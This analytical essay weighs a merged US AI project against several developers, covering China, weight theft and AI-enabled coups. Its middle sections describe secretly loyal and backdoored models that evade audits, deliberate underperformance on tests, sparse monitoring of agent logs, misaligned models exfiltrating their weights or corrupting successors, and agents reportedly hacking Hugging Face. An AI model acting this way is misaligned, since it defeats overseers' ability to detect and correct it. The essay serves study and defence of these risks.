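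Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a secretive government intends. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. American behaviour has been inconsistent too. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of powerful chips and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government fully committed to winning would be unlikely to do.

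A merger is riskier if China isn't racing yet. America would already have much of the lead it needs to take its time, and a dramatic announcement could prompt China to start racing. If China is already racing as hard as it can, merging can't provoke it much further, and the gain from pooled chips is more likely to last. So the case for merging to stay ahead of China is strongest if the people most worried about China are right, though they are also the least likely to want a pause.

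Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods of keeping AI under control with rivals, which requires no merger and little trust. No government wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A single project would have no Western competitors to worry about when sharing its safety findings, but those findings might still help China build more capable AI.

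### Stealing the weights

Even if America did everything else right, it could lose its lead through theft. If it were 12 months ahead but China had a 50% chance of immediately stealing the finished weights, its expected lead would be only about six months. This slightly overstates the loss, because a thief also needs chips to run the model, and a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies. Export controls therefore still matter after a theft, which is another reason the chip sales are odd.

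No project can protect itself completely. Katzke and Futerman note that human error, bribery, extortion and ideology can all defeat security, and that Soviet spies stole secrets from the original Manhattan Project. Strict measures, such as cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely, are expensive and may drive good researchers away. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that one unknown flaw in iPhones or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

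Rendall and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a misaligned system would send its own code to foreign governments in return for their help. They cite reports on incidents in 2026, including one in which AI agents at OpenAI were involved in hacking the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems already break rules they know about. Security against human spies would do little to stop a model that could send out its own code.

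A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money for each, and probably the best protection the government can offer. But a larger organisation is also more vulnerable in some ways. In an example from Forethought, the government merges three laboratories with 100 staff each, then hires many more people to beat China. The project might then have 1,000 staff where there had been 300, and any of them could be careless or corrupt. It would also be a more valuable target, so China might start trying to steal from it sooner, before its defences were ready.

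Scher argued for one project with simple arithmetic. If hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, their chance against each of three might fall to 33%, because they would have to divide their efforts and might want each one less. The chance that they break into at least one would then be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%, and for five projects to about 13%.

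Scher said the numbers were made up, and they depend on the break-ins being independent. If every company uses the same phones and the same messaging program, one flaw might let hackers into all three. In the extreme case where hackers get into all of them or none, the chance of a break-in is 33%, lower than the single project's 50%. The real situation is probably between that extreme and full independence. However, Scher expected security to vary a lot between companies, and thieves can look for the weakest.

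The sum also treats all three thefts as equally bad. Scher defended this by pointing out that the projects can balance one another's power only if they have similar models. That is a good reply to someone who wants several equal projects, but real companies are rarely equal, and China would gain less by stealing from the third best than from a merged project that was ahead of them all.

### Comparing like with like

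Another commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar had made an unfair comparison. They compared one advanced project with several less advanced ones on the same date, so the single project's models were more tempting to steal. The commenter argued that most of the danger comes from what a model can do, whenever it arrives, so the fair comparison is between one project and several with equally capable models. The models are then equally tempting to steal, but the single project has better security, so merging makes theft less likely. If merging also brings dangerous models sooner, that is a disadvantage to count separately.

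One author admitted some confusion but didn't fully concede. They thought China would try harder to steal from a merged project, even at the same level of capability, because it would take the American government's decision to put everything into one effort as a sign that AGI was what mattered and that America was out to dominate. The commenter found this plausible but didn't think it counted as an incentive, since the weights would be worth no more than before. The authors changed "incentive" to "motivation".

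The commenter seems right about how to make the comparison. An American merger would signal to China that the weights are valuable, but this should matter less over time, because China will know it anyway once AI can do most of a country's research. An early merger would therefore bring forward attacks that were coming anyway. How much harm this does depends on how good security is when the first dangerous models appear. A third commenter pointed out that stealing early models isn't very harmful. One author replied that they weren't confident strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

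Hadshar's main argument on theft was that several projects only have to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. She expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5, the top two levels on RAND's proposed scale for protecting model weights. SL5 is meant to withstand most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. The government could provide the security itself or make it a condition of operating. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply, although inspectors might find it hard to tell whether they had.

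She gave no detailed evidence for the figure. If she is right, security is a reason to reduce many developers to a handful, but a poor reason to go from a handful to one. The argument for merging would be much stronger if the government could barely manage SL5 for a single project. Nobody has yet shown that it can manage even one.

Davidson and Hadshar think that the better security from a merger is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and terrorists than from China, which has more skill and money and would be more determined. Stopping criminals and terrorists is a real benefit if AI makes it easy to build terrible weapons, but it does less to protect the lead, which depends on keeping the weights from China.

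China can also copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Any paying customer can do this on a small scale, so guards and locked buildings don't prevent it. The seller has to notice suspicious customers and cut them off, but if there are several sellers, a customer banned by one can go to another. A single project could keep one list of banned customers. It could also keep its best model off the market, which would be the most reliable protection but would prevent everyone else from using the model.

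## How a single project could let a few people seize power

If a single project kept its best model off the market, the people running it would have abilities that nobody else in the country had. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They think the biggest risks of such a coup come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier developers.

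They think someone at one of several similar companies could also try to seize power, but that the risk would be significantly higher with only one project. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to do so. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person starts out wanting something much more modest.

### Why seizing power takes so many people

Most coups are either military or executive, Davidson explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use the forces they command to replace the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually removes the limits on their office, for example by filling the courts with loyalists, as happened in Venezuela. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and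 expect one another to be, but Davidson thinks these democracies have recently looked less secure against executive coups.

Either kind needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow the orders, officials have to carry out the new government's decisions, and most other people have to keep going to work. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the press. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ruled.

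The soldiers needn't all support the coup, though. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Each soldier's choice therefore depends on what the others seem likely to do. A tenth of the army can prevail even if the rest dislike the new leader, as long as they all believe that everyone else has accepted the change.

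Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the people whose help a coup now requires. Davidson and his co-authors describe AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. By 2030, the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies if its AI were as efficient as a human brain. They cite an estimate that the company will have enough chips by then for about 10²³ calculations a second, and a brain may do the equivalent of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

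A ruler with such a workforce could defeat a general strike by replacing the strikers, and later replace the allies who had helped with the coup. Davidson and colleagues fear that the new regime might then last indefinitely. If the country was far enough ahead in AI, its rulers might also dominate the rest of the world.

They acknowledge that nobody had AI like this when they wrote. Replacing an army also takes much more than capable software. If a fleet of drones still needs human mechanics, some of those mechanics could refuse to help. But if a tenth of the army is enough to seize power, a plotter might need to automate only part of it.

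### AI workers who answer to one leader

The most overt way to seize power is to have AI systems built to obey a single leader, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. They worry about it most in the armed forces. A head of state is often the formal commander of the military, so demanding that autonomous weapons follow that person's orders would sound legitimate. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that programming military robots this way might be completely legal under current law.

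Armed forces will probably be careful about this, but good rules are hard to write. A robot that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts disagree. Generals may not want to leave that judgement to a machine. A government at war, or under threat of war, could also rush to deploy robots before testing them properly.

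The same thing could happen inside an AI developer. Its chief executive could replace the research staff with AI systems that take instructions from no one else, leaving few people to object.

A merger would make it harder for an AI supplier to refuse a politician's demands, though it wouldn't change who commands the army. Davidson and colleagues don't list singular loyalty among the ways a single project makes coups more likely. They point out that a government can't rewrite the terms on which a supplier sells its AI, so a company could insist that its models never serve one politician's private interests. If one of several suppliers gave in, another might still refuse and tell Congress what officials had asked for. A single project that owed its existence to the government would find this much harder. On the other hand, a president with several suppliers to choose from needs only one to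 agree.

Some models already lean slightly towards whoever they report to, without being asked. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, gave eight models from different developers documents about a fictional company whose chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Each model had to recommend how much to spend on something such as a research programme, where cuts would raise income in the short run. They told every model to be objective, and varied two sentences in the instructions to say whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

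All three groups recommended deeper cuts when the company was about to miss the target. Models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, and those that reported to the auditor by 4.3 points. In a follow-up test, four models all reported to the chief executive. The increase was 12.2 points when the chief executive would get the bonus and 4.2 points when another executive would.

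This is modest evidence. The main difference between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor was only borderline significant, and three of the eight models showed no clear sign of favouring the chief executive. Most of the eight were also small or out of date by the end of 2026, and helping a boss get a bonus is very different from helping a president dissolve Congress. But the experiment suggests that instructions to be objective may not be enough to stop a model from serving the person it works for.

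There is stronger evidence that people are playing a smaller part in building AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles the companies' disclosures. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, were writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its software. AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of the agents' activity each week, and people read about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all the records.

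People at the companies were still setting the overall direction and deciding whether to release models. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, are mainly worried that a misaligned AI system could exploit the lack of human review, but a chief executive could exploit it too. If people read 50 records a week, all of which have passed through automated filters, someone who controls the filters is unlikely to be caught by the readers.

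So far, armed forces mostly use AI to advise or assist people, who can still refuse to act. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support decisions about what to attack.

### Loyalties passed from one model to the next

People can object to a model that openly answers to one leader, but they couldn't object to a secret loyalty because they wouldn't know about it. Davidson and colleagues worry most about secretly loyal models reaching the government and the army. They think a senior executive at an AI developer is the most likely culprit, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also try. The threat assessment in *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly rates insiders' technical capability as high, because they have legitimate access to the systems and know how they work.

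In one scenario, the seizure of power happens over several generations of models. An executive first replaces human researchers with obedient AI, then orders it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. Each model helps build its successor and passes on the loyalty, until one is designing or running military systems. The army may test those systems thoroughly, but by then the loyalty is several generations old and the models may have been working hard to pass the tests.

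In 2025 an executive could hardly have built a hidden loyalty into an AI model without anyone noticing, because it would have taken a lot of technical work by other people. Automating AI research would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the developer they are auditing, or won't get to see enough of how it trained its models. They don't claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one, since detection methods will improve too.

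A merger would matter most for detecting secret loyalties. Nobody outside a single project would know as much as its own staff about how to hide a secret loyalty in an AI or find one. The project could audit itself, but it would probably use its own AI, which might have the same secret loyalty. If several developers had similar abilities, the government could have one company's AI monitor another's wherever a betrayal would be dangerous, but it could not do this if one project were far ahead of everyone else.

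The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a secret loyalty in its models, or an ordinary security flaw that let an outsider take control, could affect every AI system they used. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes a fictional scenario without robot soldiers, in which most officers consult the same AI adviser because it is the best available. A few plotters take control of it and have it tell everyone that the army already supports them. The plot uses the mechanism that Singh describes, and it would be much harder if half of the officers consulted another company's model.

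Rival developers can test each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes what it calls a rare collaboration, in which OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, though it had no commercial reason to say so. A single project would have no Western peer to test its models. But these tests were voluntary, and later experiments suggest that even a skilled outsider may miss a loyalty that has been well hidden in a model.

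### What the experiments have found

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model with publicly available weights, to favour one politician by encouraging users to act on extreme views when doing so would help that politician. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants.

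All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations with the right kind of user, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the trigger or involved a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty without looking at the models' weights or training data. They used five methods, such as asking the model directly and starting its answer for it. None of the five ever worked for auditors who knew only that a model might be secretly loyal to someone, or for auditors who knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditors knew which politician to ask about, the best result on any of the three models was 17%, and several methods still found nothing. An AI auditor that held longer conversations with the models had similar trouble.

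Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model that read samples of the data could find the harmful examples even after Lamerton and Roger had mixed them with much more harmless text, though it raised more false alarms as the share of harmful examples fell. But checking the data may not always be enough. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that models can pick up traits from data that looks innocent, and in January 2026 Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* was still proposing research on how to stop people from planting loyalties through training data.

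These results support having several projects less than they might seem to. A rival developer would have the skill to check a model's training data, but companies guard their data closely, and competition gives them a good reason to. Without the data, the rival could run only the outside tests that failed. Having several developers would provide better auditors, but someone would still have to make the companies give those auditors access to the data.

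Auditors did better in a larger experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. The behaviours included secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation, and flattery. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

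The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many different prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for looking inside the model helped less. With the best tool, the success rate reached 87% on the group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing, the tool was barely better than ordinary conversation.

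Some of these behaviours were much easier to find than the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied. A model that flatters people will probably flatter the investigator, whereas a model that favours one politician only in rare circumstances shows no sign of this until those circumstances arise. A real auditor would also not know whether there was anything to find.

The experiment in *RSI Control* (2026) more closely resembled the chain of successors that Davidson and colleagues describe. AI agents planted goals in models they were training, and an AI auditor that could only question the finished model identified the goal in a third of runs.

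None of these experiments followed a loyalty through several generations of models, and the loyalties in them were fairly simple. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies a different kind as the most concerning, in which the model always looks for ways to help its master or uses its own judgement about how to do so. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods could produce one. Researchers have now built simple versions of some of the steps that could lead to an army secretly loyal to one executive, but the full sequence is still theoretical.

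In one case outside the laboratory, people discovered in July 2025 that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can favour its owner without anyone planning it, and an executive who did plan it might be able to give the same explanation.

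### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A small group might be able to seize power even if the army and government used little AI. It would need much better AI than anyone else had, an advantage Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access. Such AI could find weaknesses in military computers, design new weapons, or plan a long campaign of elections, lawsuits and deals that gradually removed the limits on a president's power. If everyone had the same AI, the president's opponents could use it to see what was happening and respond.

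Exclusive access to the most capable AI could arise in two stages. First, the number of frontier developers might fall because training costs keep rising, because one developer uses AI to speed up its research and leaves the others behind, or because the government merges them. Access might then narrow within the remaining developers. A company might keep its most dangerous models from most of its staff, while its chief executive demanded unrestricted use. Once AI did the research, most staff would have no reason to use the best models. The few people who did use them could hide the models' capabilities, especially if a model secretly loyal to them deliberately did badly on outsiders' tests.

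A merger would complete the first stage immediately and weaken the commercial pressure to share good models with everybody else. Even if it didn't lengthen America's lead over China, it would give the project a large lead over every other organisation in America, which is the lead that matters for a coup. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties could perhaps use Chinese models, but they might have good reasons not to trust them.

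Davidson and colleagues use a fictional case, Project Prometheus, to illustrate how the dangers could combine. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to detect this, and the army fills up with machines loyal to Reeves. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and takes over.

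Reeves doesn't set out to become a dictator, and he probably thinks he is preventing something worse. The story would be less plausible if there were a second project, because the Pentagon could have hired that project to examine Reeves's systems and bought some of its robots there. But the story also depends on nobody in the government limiting what Reeves could do with his AI workforce, and a merger could include such limits.

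### Dangerous abilities in 2026

Hacking is the ability on this list that has developed furthest. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than earlier ones, and the institute had not deliberately put any weaknesses in it. A model had first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in April.

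The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was trying to stop the models, a mistake in the setup gave them a head start, and their safeguards against hacking were off. But a chief executive might well be able to turn those safeguards off, so the result is more relevant to a plot within the company than to what an ordinary customer could do. The test also does not show whether a model could break into military systems.

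In early September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the most powerful features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar approach, because letting everybody use such a model would help criminals. They would give it first to the people who protect important computer systems, and have several independent groups monitor how those people used it. Such limits still leave a few people with abilities that others lack, so it matters a lot who those people are and whether anybody outside the company has a comparable model.

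An announcement four days after the British test suggests that rivals do sometimes have comparable models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, but the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

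This was a large advance on the summer's results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier discoveries in July: an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

If a single project had discovered the weakness in December, only its staff and the officials they told would have known about it. They could have kept it for spying, at home or abroad, and probably no other Western developer would have found it. With two companies, each knew that the other might announce the weakness or help people fix it. A president who wanted to use it secretly against political opponents would have had to keep both quiet.

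The two companies haven't said exactly when they made their discoveries, so one may have been months ahead of the other. Months could be a long time to be the only one with a way to read other people's messages. Both companies also reported to the same government and agreed to keep the details secret. Having two developers made it harder for either company to be the only one with such an ability, but a few people in the companies and the government still knew something dangerous that everyone else did not.

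### Could several companies be just as dangerous?

One objection is that more companies means more chief executives who might try to take over. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project partly because he feared that the head of a private company would do this. Davidson and colleagues accept that the risk would still be serious with several companies. In another of their scenarios, a private company automates its research, builds a vast number of factories and robots, and turns them into an army when the government tries to break up the company.

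Suppose, using invented numbers, that the army buys a third of its AI from each of three projects, and that each project has an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. The chance that at least one is compromised is 14%, compared with 5% for a single project, but the chance that at least two are compromised is only 0.7%. Three suppliers are therefore much safer than one if a plotter needs most of the army, but more dangerous if a third of it is enough.

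Davidson and colleagues want an AI army to have enough suppliers that no single one could carry out a coup, but dividing up the contracts won't achieve this by itself. Davidson himself told the AXRP podcast that 10% of an AI army might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis. The other suppliers' systems, or the people commanding them, would have to be ready to resist. The suppliers would also have to be independent, because three companies that all used one project's AI to design their robots might pass on the same secret loyalty.

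A good objection to this arithmetic is that the chance wouldn't be 5% in both cases. If outsiders can't audit a single project properly, its leaders are more likely to get away with planting a loyalty and may be more tempted to try. If this raised the single project's chance above 14%, three projects would be safer even if one compromised supplier were enough for a coup. Nobody knows whether the difference is that large, but the example shows how much the case for several projects depends on rivals actually examining one another.

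Competition may also lead companies to neglect the checks that would catch someone plotting to seize power. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that sessions of Claude, Anthropic's model, spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company in a race has a strong reason to remove the people who provide that input, and its chief executive can truthfully say that rivals are doing the same. A single project with no Western rivals would be freer to keep more human reviewers.

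Davidson and colleagues agree that a merger could reduce racing. Better security would also make it harder for foreign spies to secretly make the AI loyal to them. They call the balance complex, and advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If it goes ahead, they advise building in protection against coups. They also expect military competition between countries to speed up the use of autonomous weapons. A project set up to beat China might therefore remove its human reviewers almost as quickly as a private company would.

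### A dictator who loses control of the AI

Someone who tried to seize power with AI might end up handing it to the AI instead. People who think alignment is very hard therefore see AI-enabled coups as a secondary worry, because a developer that can't reliably give its models any goal can't make them loyal to a dictator.

Davidson and colleagues reply that there is a danger of a coup whether or not developers learn to align AI. If they do learn, they can align it with one person as well as with the public. If they fail but don't realise it, a plotter may use AI that only appears loyal, and the coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself. They concede that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned.

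The difficulty of alignment protects a country from a coup only if the plotter knows about it. A plotter who had replaced the research staff with AI would have few people left to point out the problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe a process much like the spread of a secret loyalty, in which a misaligned model interferes with the training and testing of its successor, so that each generation is misaligned and more capable than the last. A leader who removed human reviewers to hide a plot would also make this process more likely.

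Secret loyalties may be easier to look for than misalignment in general. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty always favours a specific person or group. Auditors can therefore list the people and organisations with the most to gain, such as the developer's chief executive and the president, and check whether a model treats any of them differently. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found the loyalty more often once they knew which politician to ask about, although they still missed it in most attempts.

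## Whether a single project could be kept in check

In the fictional Project Prometheus, nobody limited what Nathan Reeves could ask of his AI workforce, and he could change how it trained the next model without anyone's agreement. A government that merged its AI developers could write limits on both powers into the project's charter. Forethought advises working on good versions of either arrangement rather than campaigning for or against a merger. That advice depends partly on such limits holding.

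### Why design might matter more

Forethought argues that it is hard to tell whether one project would generally be better than several, but easy to tell that a project accountable to Congress and the courts would be better than one accountable to nobody. Finding an easy way to detect secret loyalties probably wouldn't do harm, whereas a successful campaign for or against a merger might turn out to have done so.

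One commenter on Forethought's note expected the president to leave the details of a merger to lower officials. If so, the details would also be easier to influence than the decision to merge. People who consider a merger inevitable have even more reason to work on the details early. Forethought agrees that this would follow if a merger were inevitable, but doubts that it is.

To illustrate the argument with invented scores, suppose a good single project is worth 80 points and a bad one 20, and that several projects are worth 5 points more in each case. Making a merger 10 percentage points less likely gains half a point. Making a good version 10 percentage points more likely, whichever arrangement the government chooses, gains 6 points.

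But these scores hold only if a good version stays good. If a well-designed single project had a 50% chance of turning into a bad one, it would be worth only 50 points, and several well-designed projects that kept to their rules would be worth 35 more. The number of projects could then matter a great deal, because it would affect how long the good design lasted.

The main objection to relying on design to keep a single project in check, which Forethought also raises, is that the checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project's leaders or the government could more easily abandon them. A company with rivals has to keep selling good models or lose its customers. A monopolist that sells them only because a rule requires it can ask for an exemption, and the officials who decide may themselves depend on its AI.

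Competition also depends partly on policy, since antitrust law helps keep the companies apart and a determined government could merge them. But investors, staff and Congress would notice a merger and could fight it, whereas a single project could drop an internal rule in an afternoon without telling anybody. To judge any safeguard, it therefore helps to know whose agreement the project would need to remove it and who would find out.

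### A project that may only pre-train

In the design that limits the central project to pre-training and safety testing, more than five private companies would adapt and sell its models and check for risks in particular uses. The project could do some later-stage training, but only for its own permitted work, such as turning a model into an agent that does AI research. Enforcing the ban on everything else would require close monitoring. Forethought suggests the limits could cover making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies and lobbying politicians.

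Western developers would no longer compete to pre-train larger models, and the public would still have several sellers to choose from. Supporters also hope to prevent monopoly pricing, which would require a regulator to cap the fee that the project charges private companies. In the earlier example, an AI service cost $10 a month per customer to provide, and a monopolist earned the most by charging $55. Without a cap, the project could charge the companies $45 per customer, which would raise their costs to $55, and competition couldn't push the price below that. Customers would pay the monopoly price even with 50 companies to choose from, and the project would collect the profit.

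The permission to build AI research agents is a bigger weakness. It would leave the project with the ability most useful for getting far ahead of everyone else. The project could also plant a secret loyalty in a model, and every company's products might inherit it. The companies would at least employ people who knew how to examine a model, but the experiments on secret loyalties suggest these people might find little without the training data.

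The project could abandon the arrangement more easily if the companies used the models through its computers, because it could cut them off in a day. Companies with copies of the weights could keep serving customers whatever the project did, and with enough chips they might start pre-training again. But their copies would go out of date, and each one would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

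Forethought has proposed a version of this for any developer that gets far ahead. The leader would have to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the others would be about a year behind. If faster AI research raised that to tenfold each month, they would be about a month behind. The rule would stop the leader's advantage from growing without limit, though a month's lead could by then matter as much as a year's lead had before. Forethought thinks that measures like this, along with outside oversight and cheap access to models close to the best, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

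### Guarding against the project's own leaders

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments build protections against a coup into any single project. They prefer a partnership between government and private companies to nationalisation, with contracts that let each side veto especially dangerous work. An executive could then refuse an improper order from the president, and officials could stop an executive who was out of control. Congressional committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project, and no one person inside it would have much power to act alone.

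Written rules would require the AI to follow the law and forbid anyone from using it for a person's or party's political gain. Davidson and colleagues would also give different people access to different abilities, because some abilities are too dangerous to sell to everyone.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
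| Hacking | At first, only people who protect critical computer systems |
| AI research | The project's staff and its auditors |
| Planning and strategy | The public if possible; otherwise at least staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Other safeguards are technical. Different teams of people would control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work. Several people would review the code. Right after training, staff would take a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several places, so that anyone who later altered the model would leave evidence. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted during training, because the model would already contain it when fingerprinted. A team of testers would therefore try to plant one themselves, under realistic conditions, to see whether the other safeguards caught it. The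 AI would also alert outsiders if someone asked it to help with a coup.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but give several reasons to adopt them anyway. Removing some, such as a supplier's terms of service, would require more than one party's consent, and legislators who receive regular reports on the project would object if the reports stopped. A leader would also have less of an excuse to remove safeguards that take up little of researchers' time. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in making a seizure difficult.

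They also think that many people who might seize power are opportunists. This seems to be their best reply, because it doesn't require a safeguard to survive a determined attack. If Reeves had needed three other people's approval to change the next model's training, he might never have considered making the model loyal to himself.

The reply about consent is weaker for a single project than for several. Legislators can defend their right to information only while they have some power over the project, and they can't tell whether a report is complete if nobody outside the project can check it. Laws are harder to repeal than a company's internal policies, as Davidson and colleagues point out, but they are also harder to pass. Few of the measures existed as law in 2026, and a hurried merger might happen before the rest were passed.

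### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two of these safeguards, a supplier's terms of service and review by the courts, were tested in practice in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

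On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military business. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

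Hegseth had acted under two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

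Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

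The Pentagon didn't need to wait. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the military had stopped using Claude. Lin's ruling came exactly six months after Trump's order, when the phase-out was due to end anyway, and it left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because it didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. The courts did restrain the government, but slowly, and a project close to superintelligence could change a great deal in six months.

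### What rival suppliers did to each side's bargaining power

Competition between AI companies mostly helped the Pentagon. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms, but it couldn't stop the military from buying a similar service elsewhere. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". If he was right, Anthropic's refusal did less to limit what the government could do than to change its supplier.

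But the Pentagon couldn't switch immediately, which gave Anthropic some power for a while, especially where the government had no good substitute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". The government required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the phase-out. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities.

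A single project might be better able to refuse improper orders because the government would have no other supplier, but the government would also have much more reason to coerce it. Blacklisting the project would leave the military without frontier AI, so a defence secretary in Hegseth's position would probably turn to his other threat and compel it to cooperate. A project that owed its charter, money and security to the government would be poorly placed to resist.

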